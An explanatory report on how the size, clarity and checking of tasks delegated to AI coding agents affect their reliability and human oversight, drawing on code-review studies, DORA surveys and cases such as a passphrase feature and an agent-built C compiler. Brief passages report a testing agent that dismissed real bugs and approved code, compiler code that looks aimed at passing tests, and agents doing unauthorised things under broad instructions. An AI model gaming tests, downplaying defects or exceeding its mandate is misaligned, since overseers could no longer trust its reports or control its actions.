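# How the size and clarity of delegated tasks affect AI agents' reliability and human oversight

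## What people decide when they hand work to an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Anyone who delegates decides, on purpose or by default, how large the task is, how precisely to describe it, who divides it into parts and when someone checks the work. These decisions affect the agent's reliability, which is how often it does a task correctly. They also affect oversight, which is a person's ability to notice that the work is wrong or unwanted and to correct or stop it. Most of the measurements and examples in this report come from software development.

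### One feature, three ways to ask for it

Lynch maintains PicoShare, a small open-source website for sharing files. The site's owner uploads a file and gets a direct download link, which anyone can use without signing up. *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, 2026) describes using a coding agent called OpenCode to add passphrase protection to these links, a fairly simple change of about 1,500 lines of new code.

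A person could give an agent the same feature request in quite different forms. The shortest is a single sentence: "Add passphrase protection to shared links." This does not specify whether a link should have its own passphrase or reuse PicoShare's existing one, which the administrator uses to log in. It also does not specify what happens to links that people have already sent out, or how many wrong guesses a visitor gets. The agent has to decide each of these, and it may well decide sensibly. The request is an example of underspecification, which means that the agent lacks information it needs to do what the person wants, or has it only in ambiguous form.

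A person could instead write a specification, a statement of what they want, under what limits, and how they will judge success. OpenAI, in its guidance for its coding agent Codex, recommends four parts. For PicoShare they might read:

- Goal: the owner can set a passphrase on any link, and a visitor must enter it before the download starts.
- Context: the code that creates links and serves files, plus the existing administrator login.
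- Constraints: old links keep working, the administrator login stays as it is, and the database never holds a passphrase in readable form.
- Done when: automated tests show that the right passphrase gets the file, a wrong one does not, and an unprotected link behaves as before.

The constraints also fix part of the task's scope, meaning what it includes and excludes and what the agent may touch along the way.

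The person could instead split the feature into ten subtasks and review each result before handing over the next. The first subtask might add a place in the database to store a passphrase, and the second might add a box to the upload form. Lynch's case also had ten subtasks, but the agent wrote the list and then worked straight through it.

### Four choices inside one request

These requests differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to learn much from comparing them. If the ten reviewed subtasks produce better work than the single-sentence request, the cause might be the smaller pieces, the clearer wording, how the person divided the job, or the reviews.

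| Request | Size of each piece | Clarity | Who divides the work | When someone or something checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Whole feature | Low | The agent | A person, at the end |
| Specification with tests | Whole feature | High | The agent | Tests during the work, a person at the end |
| Ten reviewed subtasks | Roughly a tenth of the feature | Depends on how the person words each one | The person | A person, after each subtask |

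Size, or granularity, is how much work each delegated task contains. It is different from clarity, though the two are easy to confuse. "Make the passphrase box nicer" is a tiny but vague request, while the specification above covers the whole feature and is fairly exact.

Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks. A person, the agent or other software can do this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists granularity, autonomy and monitoring as separate axes of delegation. It contrasts atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, with open-ended delegation, in which the agent has the authority to break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. A list of ten subtasks therefore doesn't show how much freedom the agent had. Lynch's agent wrote its own list, which gave it more freedom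 than working from a person's list would have.

The last decision is when to check the work. A checkpoint is a point where work stops or becomes visible so that a person or program can check it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed professional developers and sorted their oversight into four forms, which occur at different times. A priori control comes before the request, for instance when the PicoShare owner bars the agent from the live database. In co-planning, the owner and the agent work out the list of subtasks before the agent writes any code. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work, and post hoc review means examining the finished change.

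Agents can also create checkpoints, and these aren't always useful. Lynch once left a long task running overnight and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch (a separate line of work in the code) and had been waiting for an answer since.

How much checking a job deserves also depends on the job itself. The factors Tomašev and colleagues consider include verifiability, which is how difficult and expensive it is to validate the outcome, and reversibility, which is how far the effects can be undone. A draft of the passphrase feature is easy to discard, but it is much harder to recover people's uploaded files if the agent deletes them while restructuring the database.

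### From the request to the finished change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs between a request and its result. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions, a list of available tools, and notes on permissions and the working folder. If the model responds with a request to use a tool, such as one to open the file that handles downloads, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model responds with a message to the user, such as a question or a report that a feature is finished, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

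An agent can make hundreds of tool calls between receiving a request and sending its final message, and each call makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so on a large enough task the agent works partly from a condensed record of the earlier stages.

Sources use the word "agent" differently. Lynch uses it only for the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that software a harness and treats the harness and model together as the thing being tested. The second usage suits delegation better, because a person who delegates a job hands it to both.

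An agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether the job is done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, a test suite gives some evidence of the outcome. Bender's *Testing Overview* explains that an automated test is a small piece of code that calls one part of a system, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. Bender's sample test has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the result is −3. A suite is a collection of such tests, often hundreds or thousands. For PicoShare, one test might request a protected file with the wrong passphrase and pass only if the site refuses the request.

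A test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, though. Suppose the new passphrase page works, but the old direct download address still serves the file to anyone who knows that address. If no test tries it, every test passes. An error that the available automatic checks do not reveal is called a silent defect.

Finished code normally reaches the rest of the project through a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review before joining the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request puts the description, the altered lines, the automated check results and the discussion in one place, and that reviewers can comment line by line. Developers can also stack pull requests, breaking a large change into a chain of smaller ones that people review and merge independently. The size of the task can therefore differ from the size of the delivery. Lynch's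 agent worked through ten subtasks, and the feature arrived as one pull request. An agent could also take on a whole feature as a single task and deliver it as several pull requests.

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change, often before it joins the main code. At Google, a reviewer who marks a change "looks good to me" approves it and vouches that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. When the author is an agent, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

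### What it means to succeed half the time

An agent can build the passphrase feature correctly once and get it wrong the next time from an identical request, because a model's output varies between runs. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. In coding evaluations the grader is usually a set of tests, so a reported success can still contain a defect that the tests don't catch.

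Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose one agent always succeeds at five of ten tasks and always fails at the other five, while another succeeds half the time at every task. Both average 50%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as outcome consistency. If *p* is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of one task, that task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores 0. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1, so the consistency score means little without the average success rate.

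When an agent consistently succeeds at some jobs and fails at others, people can learn which ones to hand over. They can't learn this if the agent succeeds or fails at random on every job, though trying again may help.

Anthropic describes two measures of repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on each independent try, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The higher figure is useful only to a person who can check the attempts and tell which ones succeeded.

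Rabanser and colleagues include three more things in reliability. Robustness is whether the agent performs as well when a tool fails or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how much harm the agent's failures cause.

Unlike these measures, the time horizon takes the size of the task into account. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. For most tasks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It also runs agents on the same tasks and, for each agent, fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the probability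 of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted probability is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the predicted probability falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon uses hours of human work as a measure of task difficulty. A two-hour horizon at 50% means an agent has roughly even odds of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent's own running time is different, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human in the comparison is also new to the job, closer to a freelancer on the first day than to Lynch working on PicoShare. The 50% combines both kinds of uncertainty from the ten-task example, because at a given length an agent always completes some tasks, never completes others, and completes the rest only on some tries.

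METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Lynch thought the ten PicoShare subtasks were independent enough to run in parallel. If so, the feature is closer to ten short tasks than to one long one, and its total length would overstate how hard it is for an agent.

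### Feeling careful, checking, and finding the error

Suppose the agent returns the feature with the silent defect described earlier, leaving the old download address open to everyone. Whether the owner "oversaw" the work depends on which of three meanings the word has. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these meanings for an experiment in which programmers used an agent that sometimes delivered planted silent defects.

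Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they evaluated the work. The researchers measure it by asking people to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioral oversight is what the person visibly does to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running the program on their own inputs, or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is a yes-or-no measure of whether the person's evaluation found the planted defect and dealt with it.

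A PicoShare reviewer might read the whole change, try three wrong passphrases, feel confident and merge it while the old address still serves the file. The reviewer did real checks, but the oversight still failed to protect the person who uploaded the file. Effective oversight is also the hardest of the three to measure in ordinary work, because someone has to know where the error is before they can score whether a reviewer found it. A company can easily count reviews, but requiring a person to approve every subtask guarantees at most that approvals happen.

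### Three views of how to choose

One view is that people should delegate small, closely specified tasks and review each result before the next task begins. Another is that they should hand over the whole goal and let the agent divide it. A third is that the right task size depends on what can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues' version of this third view is contract-first decomposition, which keeps dividing a task until each piece can be verified with the available tests, proofs or other means.

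The disagreement is partly about how steeply agents' success falls as tasks get longer, and whether splitting a task restores it or adds new errors where the pieces meet. It is also about how well agents fill the gaps in a vague request, and whether broad instructions lead them to do things nobody asked for. The rest is about people, including how much of what they want they can write down before the work starts, whether approving a plan or a step gives them real control, and whether they would have been more likely to catch the open download address in ten small reviews than in one large one.

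## The case for small, closely specified tasks

People who favour small, closely specified tasks argue that an agent is more likely to get a small task right, and that people can catch its mistakes before other work depends on them and can actually read what it returns. *Task Decomposition for Codex CLI*, a 2026 guide to working with OpenAI's coding agent, argues that a session's success depends on "how you scope the work you hand to the agent" rather than on the choice of model.

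The guide favors small tasks mainly because an agent's context window is limited. A developer keeps a picture of the whole project in long-term memory, but an agent has only what fits in the window. On a big task, the window fills with material that no longer matters, and the work gets worse. A small task also has a clearer end. According to the guide, a task is too vague to delegate if the person assigning it can't write a concrete "done when" line.

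Suppose an agent working on PicoShare begins with a subtask in which it writes code that stores passphrases in readable form, which the specification forbids. If someone reviews that subtask before the agent continues, they have only a few lines to fix. If nobody reviews the code until the whole feature is finished, the upload form, the download page and the tests may all depend on the mistake.

Tasks can also be too small. The guide's rule of thumb is one pull request per task, so work that a person would review together should be given to the agent together. The guide recommends keeping changes to one to three closely linked files in one task and splitting changes to five or more loosely related files. Breaking a three-file change into nine sessions counts as a mistake, because coordinating and reviewing them would take longer than the work itself.

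Software teams were splitting work into small, closely specified tasks long before they had agents. *How Micro Is Your Tasking?* (2017) describes projects that used 30-minute tasks, after the teams had tried sizes from 10 hours down to 15 minutes. The aim was to hand someone a task and never have to look inside it while they worked. The article holds that "the smaller the tasks we can break the scope into, the better", because bigger tasks were hard to manage, but below 30 minutes the constant switching became too annoying. This is one practitioner's experience rather than a measurement.

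### How much code a reviewer can read

If each task is one pull request, it matters how big a pull request can get before people stop reviewing it properly. The most specific answer comes from a study at Cisco Systems that finished in May 2006, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software before it was merged into the main code. Smart Bear, which made the review tool, analysed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code.

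Smart Bear judged reviewers by defect density, the number of defects they found per 1,000 lines of code. Density dropped sharply once a change passed 200 lines, and the company concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the maximum. Reviewers also found fewer defects when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Together, the two limits imply that nobody should review for much more than an hour at a time.

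By these numbers, the PicoShare feature, at about 1,500 lines, is nearly four times too big for one review. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take almost four hours. Ten pieces of 150 lines would take just as long in total, but each would need only about 23 minutes, which is short enough for a person to stay focused.

The Cisco study is decent evidence that people find fewer defects per line in big changes, but much weaker evidence for the exact limits. It didn't randomly assign the size of changes, and large ones may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find. Nobody knew how many defects each change really had. The study's totals also imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous changes could account for that.

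Smart Bear found the same ambiguity elsewhere in its data. In about 15% of reviews, the author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found barely any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less careful. Smart Bear read a random sample of 300 such reviews and concluded firmly that the authors had caught their own mistakes. For the large changes, AgileConnection's article gives only the drop in defect density and the remark that reviewers won't want to spend weeks on a review. It leaves the statistical methods and controls to a book.

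Google's developers keep their changes far smaller than Cisco's limit. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the logs of about 9 million changes that Google's developers reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, compared with 44 at AMD and 263 at Lucent in earlier research, and more than a tenth altered a single line. Developers waited a median of under an hour for a first response to small changes, compared with about five hours for very large ones.

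This huge dataset is good evidence of what Google does, but it doesn't test whether small changes get better reviews. For that, Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies that found fewer useful comments and longer delays as changes grew. At Google, the number of comments per change rose with size to a peak of 12.5 at about 1,250 lines, which is only one comment per hundred lines. There also seems to be a lower limit on size. In a survey of 44 engineers about a recent change, some of the least satisfied answers concerned reviews of changes of one word or two lines. Only two of the 44 reported that the reviewers' comments had found a bug.

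### Finding mistakes before they spread

Failed tests, crashes and user complaints reveal problems, as code review does, and they come sooner when work is released in small pieces. This is the core of the argument from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018.

In older ways of working, each handover from developers to testers or operations staff took a lot of effort, so teams saved up months of work and handed it over together. They could then wait weeks or months to hear about a problem. DORA's *Working in small batches* argues that automated testing and release make frequent handovers practical. When something breaks, the team has only a few recent changes to search, and if it has built the wrong thing, it has wasted less effort. DORA recommends pieces of work that take hours or a couple of days, and considers anything longer than a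 week too big. It also warns against bundling small changes together for testing or release, because this delays feedback.

Developers can release a piece of a feature before users can see it, which DORA calls dark launching. PicoShare's owner could deploy the database change and the passphrase check, and run tests against them, before the upload form has a passphrase box.

DORA thinks this matters more now that AI writes code. For its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July. Greater AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability, meaning more releases that needed immediate repair and more unplanned rework. DORA suspects the instability is partly because larger batches of code are harder to review.

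The survey scored each team's batch size from the lines of code in its latest change, the number of changes in a typical release, and how long a developer takes to finish an assigned task. On teams with smaller batches, AI adoption was associated with better product performance and less friction in people's work. DORA could not confirm either benefit on teams with very large batches. However, people on small-batch teams reported slightly smaller gains in individual effectiveness from AI. DORA suggests this is because AI makes people feel effective by producing a lot of code quickly. It considers better products worth the smaller gains in individual effectiveness.

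These findings come from a single survey in which people reported on their own work, and DORA cautions that its results are comparisons, not proven effects. Teams that work in small batches are probably better organised in other ways. The survey also combines small tasks, small changes and small releases into a single score, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped. DORA now recommends small batches as a "critical countermeasure" to the instability that comes with AI, but the benefits it reported in 2025 were for product performance and friction, and the survey did not show that small batches reduce instability.

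Later reports put more weight on review. DevOps Paradox's podcast episode *DOP 365* (2026) summarises DORA's May 2026 report on AI's return on investment as a warning that organisations without strong reviews and clear workflows amplify chaos when they adopt AI. In October, Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) presented data from more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs in August. Many of the problems with oversized changes and broken builds from the start of the year had eased. Most teams still weren't shipping faster, because people were starting more work, and reviewing and integrating it hadn't become nearly as easy as starting it. If such a team made its tasks smaller, it could end up with a longer queue of small changes to review.

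### What happened when researchers split the tasks

The evidence so far is about finding errors. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues tested whether human workers also make fewer errors when tasks are smaller.

In the experiment, 110 people each did one of three kinds of task, both whole and split into parts, with and without interruptions, in random order. In the whole version of the arithmetic task, people added up a ten-item receipt and entered the total. In the split version, they saw one item at a time and added it to a running total. The sorting task had them drag seven lines of numbers into order in the whole version and compare the lines two at a time in the split version. For the transcription task, they heard a 30-second audio clip whole and in five parts cut at natural pauses. The interruptions were small sums that popped up eight times, about ten seconds apart,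 and blocked the task until the person solved them.

People made fewer errors with the split version of all three tasks. In the researchers' statistical model, about 10% of the whole-receipt totals were wrong, compared with about 5% of the item-by-item ones. On average, 77% of participants preferred the split format, although the work took longer overall. An uninterrupted receipt took around 55 seconds whole, and splitting it added about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, or about 19 according to its regression.

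The evidence on interruptions is weaker. Interruptions seemed to slow people down on whole tasks but not on split ones, though the difference between the formats was significant only at the 10% level. They had no detectable effect on errors in either format.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that splitting helped because people had to do less of the thinking in their heads. For example, a person who enters a running total no longer has to remember it. Transcription fits this explanation, since people given the whole clip already paused and restarted it, and the split version took no longer than the whole one. If they are right, the benefit came from a good procedure, and small tasks were just the researchers' way of imposing it. The order of the tasks can matter too. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found in *Chain Reactions* that people finished simple writing microtasks faster when the previous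 one was of the same type.

Adding up a receipt is very different from building a software feature. The researchers chose tasks that divide cleanly and have a clear right answer, and they note that many complex tasks have no obvious divisions. They also divided the tasks themselves, and the results don't include the time this took.

### What the agent makers advise

Companies that make coding agents give similar advice. GitHub says its Copilot agent does better with clear, well-scoped tasks, ideally with a clear description of the problem and complete acceptance criteria. Its examples include fixing bugs, increasing test coverage and updating documentation. OpenAI recommends the four-part request from the PicoShare example because it helps Codex make fewer assumptions and produce work that is easier to review.

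Most of this advice is about clarity, and the makers are less strict about size. GitHub adds that Copilot can handle larger tasks, though they may take a bit longer. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes a goal mode that gives Codex one persistent objective for work that may take many steps. Their guides also offer advice rather than evidence. OpenAI based its guide to how its own staff use Codex on interviews with its engineers and internal usage data. That experience may well be useful, but it can't replace a test that gives agents the same job whole and in pieces and compares the results.

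For jobs too long for one session, the advice is to write the specification first and keep it in files. *Task Decomposition for Codex CLI* describes a version based on OpenAI's guidance, with four documents. In the first, a person writes the goals, constraints and "done when" conditions, which then stay fixed. In the second, the agent drafts a plan of ordered milestones for the person to approve. In the third, the person explains how the agent should work and when it should test. The fourth is the agent's running log of progress and decisions. The agent has to pass the tests for each milestone before it starts the next, so although the steps are small, a program rather than a person does most of the checking between them.

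### Who does the dividing

The main objection is that somebody has to divide the job and describe every part before the work starts. Describing ten PicoShare subtasks in four parts each would take forty statements for a fairly simple feature. A person who can write all forty has already done much of the design. DORA concedes that splitting work well can be difficult and takes experience.

One reply is that people should now be doing this work. DORA wants small batches to shift developers' attention from generating code to "thoughtful decomposition and verification". The Codex guide says decomposition "is not overhead" and calls it an engineering discipline. This argument is fairly persuasive when applied to people who know their code well. The developers at Cisco and Google were splitting up changes they were writing themselves, so they could see where one piece ended and the next began.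 But someone who delegates a feature to an agent may never have read the code it will change.

The other reply is that the agent can help specify the tasks. According to *Getting Started with GitHub Copilot Coding Agent* (2025), Copilot can help write well-structured issues (GitHub's term for task descriptions) before a person assigns them to it, and Codex has a planning mode in which it interviews the user first. This saves a lot of typing, but the agent then does some of the dividing, and the person has to review that work too. If the agent's list for PicoShare omits the old download address, all ten pieces can pass their reviews and the files will still be open to anyone who has that address.

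## The case for handing over whole goals

A person who splits a job into parts has to know roughly how to do it. If PicoShare's owner has forgotten the old download address, their list of subtasks will omit it. An agent given the whole goal, "nobody downloads a protected file without the passphrase", might come across that address while reading the code. People who favour handing over whole goals think the agent should divide the job, because it can read the code as it works.

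They also object that frequent checks slow the work. If the PicoShare agent waited an hour after each of ten subtasks, the waiting alone could fill a working day. An hour is about how long Google's developers typically wait for a first response to a small change. The total reading time stays about the same, so frequent checks mostly add delay and switching between jobs.

### When the subordinate knows more

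Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has the right to overrule a subordinate but knows too little to use it approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

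In their model, the two choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to the superior on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by making an effort, which is costly. Leaving out the cost of effort, a superior who keeps formal authority can expect

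*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

An informed superior picks their own favourite, and an uninformed one approves the subordinate's. If the superior gives formal authority away, the expected value is

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*,

because an informed subordinate now picks freely and takes the superior's suggestion only when uninformed.

Suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.8, *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6. Keeping authority is worth 63.6 to the superior, and giving it away is worth 60. But a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more to gain from investigating, so *e* rises. If it rises to 0.8, giving authority away is worth 70. The superior will also investigate less, but even if *E* falls to 0.2, giving authority away is worth 68, still more than keeping it was. However, the superior loses control, since the subordinate's choice stands even when the superior knows of a better one.

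The whole gain in this example comes from the subordinate's extra effort. If effort stayed the same, keeping authority would never be worse than delegating, and here it would be better by *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, or 3.6. This makes the result hard to apply to AI agents, because there is no obvious reason an agent would investigate harder after its owner promised not to interfere. The point about information applies to agents much better, since an owner who hasn't read the code can approve ten subtasks in a row without controlling any of them. Aghion and Tirole describe the same thing happening to overloaded managers, who endorse many poor projects because they have no time to look into them.

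Under the model, superiors should still keep the decisions they know most about and delegate those that matter less to them, those where they can trust the subordinate, and those too novel for them to have much expertise. A middle option is contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts without approval and the superior can stop the work later at some loss. A pull request for a whole feature works much like this, because the owner can still refuse it and lose only the work. Aghion and Tirole support this theory mainly with anecdotes about large companies.

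### Gaps in every specification

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The contract leaves out that the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas, though both sides intend this. A complete contract would say what each side must do in every possible circumstance, which economists and legal scholars consider routinely impossible. People can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

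Between people, shared norms fill many of the gaps in instructions. If a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired on the same terms will walk around the vase, because law, custom and the prospect of blame add implied terms to the job. A fixed rule such as "never break anything" wouldn't replace this judgment, because the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

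Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, the scores developers use to train an AI, but written requests have the same gaps. The four-part PicoShare specification prohibits storing readable passphrases in the database but doesn't mention the server's log files. A longer specification would leave out something else. Explaining what the feature is for helps the agent fill gaps that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason to state the purpose, but a weaker reason to delegate large tasks, because a person can state the purpose of a small task too.

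Armies have long given orders this way. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The US Army calls this mission command, and the German army calls it *Auftragstaktik*. Officers ordered to take a bridge that turns out to be destroyed can look for another crossing if they know the aim is to get the division across the river by morning. The practice depends on shared training and doctrine, on commanders who know how their officers think, and on officers who will answer for what they do.

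### What gets lost between agents

In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to Agentic AI's *Cognition / Devin*, Yan argued that agents fail when they receive a short message about their subtask instead of the full record of the work so far.

*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) reports a session in which Yan gave the example of two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds the background and the other makes the bird. The background comes out looking like Super Mario, and the bird looks as if it belongs in a different game. Both agents followed their instructions, but every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and agents working at the same time can't see each other's decisions. Yan preferred to have one agent do the work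 in sequence. When the record of a long job outgrew the context window, Cognition condensed the record with a model it had trained for that purpose.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes similar trouble at some teams that gave planning, execution and review to separate agents. They found that context was lost at every handoff and that the agents spent more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on coordinating than on the work. Kent Beck, who created the programming method called extreme programming, argues in *Genie Lessons* that swarms of agents leave the engineer to do the coordinating, when what matters is describing a result and hearing back whether it is feasible and what it would cost.

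These are reports of experience, and experiments on multi-agent systems are better evidence. The argument also applies mostly to dividing work among agents. If one agent completes ten subtasks in a single session and a person reviews them, the agent still has its record of the earlier subtasks.

Cognition has since changed its position, announcing in April 2026 that it had built some multi-agent features into Devin (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises the new rule as one agent writing the code while others advise or review. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. That is a lot of bugs to leave in supposedly finished work, and the count excludes any that both agents missed.

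Cognition thinks the review works partly because the reviewer starts without the writer's context. The reviewer's context window isn't full of old material, and a reviewer that has never seen the instructions may question something the writer assumed. Losing context at a handoff can therefore help when the next job is checking. Customers can still hand Devin a whole goal, but it now has manager agents that divide week-long jobs among other agents. Cognition is still working on making the results coherent.

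### Steps that better models stopped needing

One argument for handing over whole goals is that agents are improving, so any task size people settle on today will soon be too small. The best account of this is Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), which describes building whole applications from requests of one to four sentences.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as its context window filled, so an earlier harness kept restarting it with fresh context and handoff notes. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so a later version of the harness dropped the restarts. That version still worked in "sprints" of one feature each, with a second agent testing each one. The version for Opus 4.6 dropped the sprints too and moved the testing to the end of the run. According to the article, each part of a harness reflects an assumption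 about what the model can't do on its own, and those assumptions go out of date.

The article's one direct comparison favours more structure, though. Opus 4.5 was given a one-sentence request for a retro game maker. Working alone, the agent produced an app in which the game didn't respond to any input. The full harness expanded the request into a specification of 16 features over ten sprints and produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covered only one request, and the two runs differed in planning, division of work, checking and spending, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered.

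The short requests still needed a specification, which a planning agent wrote. When Anthropic tried skipping this step, the coding agent started building straight away and made a less complete application. The planner described what to deliver and left the technical details open, because a mistake in the details would spread through everything built on them. Commanders state intent in a similar way. Before each sprint, the coding and testing agents agreed in writing on what "done" meant, and one sprint had 27 criteria.

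The testing agent also needed work. In early runs it found real bugs, then dismissed them as minor and approved the code. Its developer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions. Audiences rarely see this work in a demonstration. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) describes, two Anthropic staff members discuss the systems behind such demonstrations, including one in which an agent builds a browser from a single prompt in five or six hours.

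### Two weeks on a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much longer run in early 2026, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

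Carlini specified the goal and some of the design, and left the rest to the agents. Each agent chose its next piece of work and claimed it by writing a small file, so that no two did the same thing. The agents divided the goal into small pieces, which nobody was reviewing. The finished compiler averages about 50 lines per session, far below the 200 lines that Smart Bear recommended for one review.

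Carlini used tests for that instead and put most of the effort into them, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the program that checks their work is even slightly inaccurate. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The Linux kernel caused a different problem. It was effectively one giant task, and all 16 agents would hit the same bug, fix it and overwrite each other's fixes. They were stuck on the whole goal until Carlini found a way to divide it. His test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler he could treat as correct, and a random remainder with the new compiler, so any failure had to come from the remainder. Each agent could then work on different files.

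The goal could also be short because other people had already written the details. C has a published standard, large test suites and a working compiler to compare against, whereas PicoShare's passphrase feature has none of these.

Even so, the tests left gaps. The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that it fails to detect many semantic errors, which are mistakes in a program's meaning rather than its syntax. Carlini's team of agents could have used an existing free collection of tests for the relevant rules. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code for Modular and found several design choices that looked aimed at passing tests.

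Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work in economics showing that rewarding measurable tasks draws effort away from unmeasurable ones, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, was excited, but uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

### Latitude without norms or accountability

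People usually give latitude to someone who shares their norms and has something to lose. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, Bara (2026) argues that an AI agent meets neither condition because it lacks professional judgment, can't recognise when a task is underspecified in ways that matter, and can't be held meaningfully accountable by a court or employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties such as damages and lost work seem hard to apply to AI.

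Tomašev and colleagues also worry that AI agents obey too readily. Human subordinates have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they follow without thinking hard. For current AI models, this zone covers nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent without any of them questioning it. Agents with broad instructions may also do things that nobody authorised.

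The reply about norms is that people don't follow them only to avoid penalties. Most people would walk around the vase even if they were alone, because they have internalised the blame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought developers could build something similar, an AI that predicts what a community would judge wrongful and counts it as a loss. They wrote before today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can often supply the implied term on their own.

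Bara's claim that agents can't recognise an underspecified task is too strong, and the framework has had no field test. Lynch's agent noticed a gap in its instructions when it stopped overnight to ask what to name a branch, although that gap didn't matter. In the session that jxnl.co reports, Yan lists knowing when to involve a person among the skills agents still lack.

The reply to concerns about accountability is that a person remains responsible. The first principle in Bara's own framework is that every AI output has a named human owner. The law often takes a similar approach to human subordinates. Aghion and Tirole describe the legal view that a superior who had the power to intervene should answer for harm when the subordinate can't pay for it.

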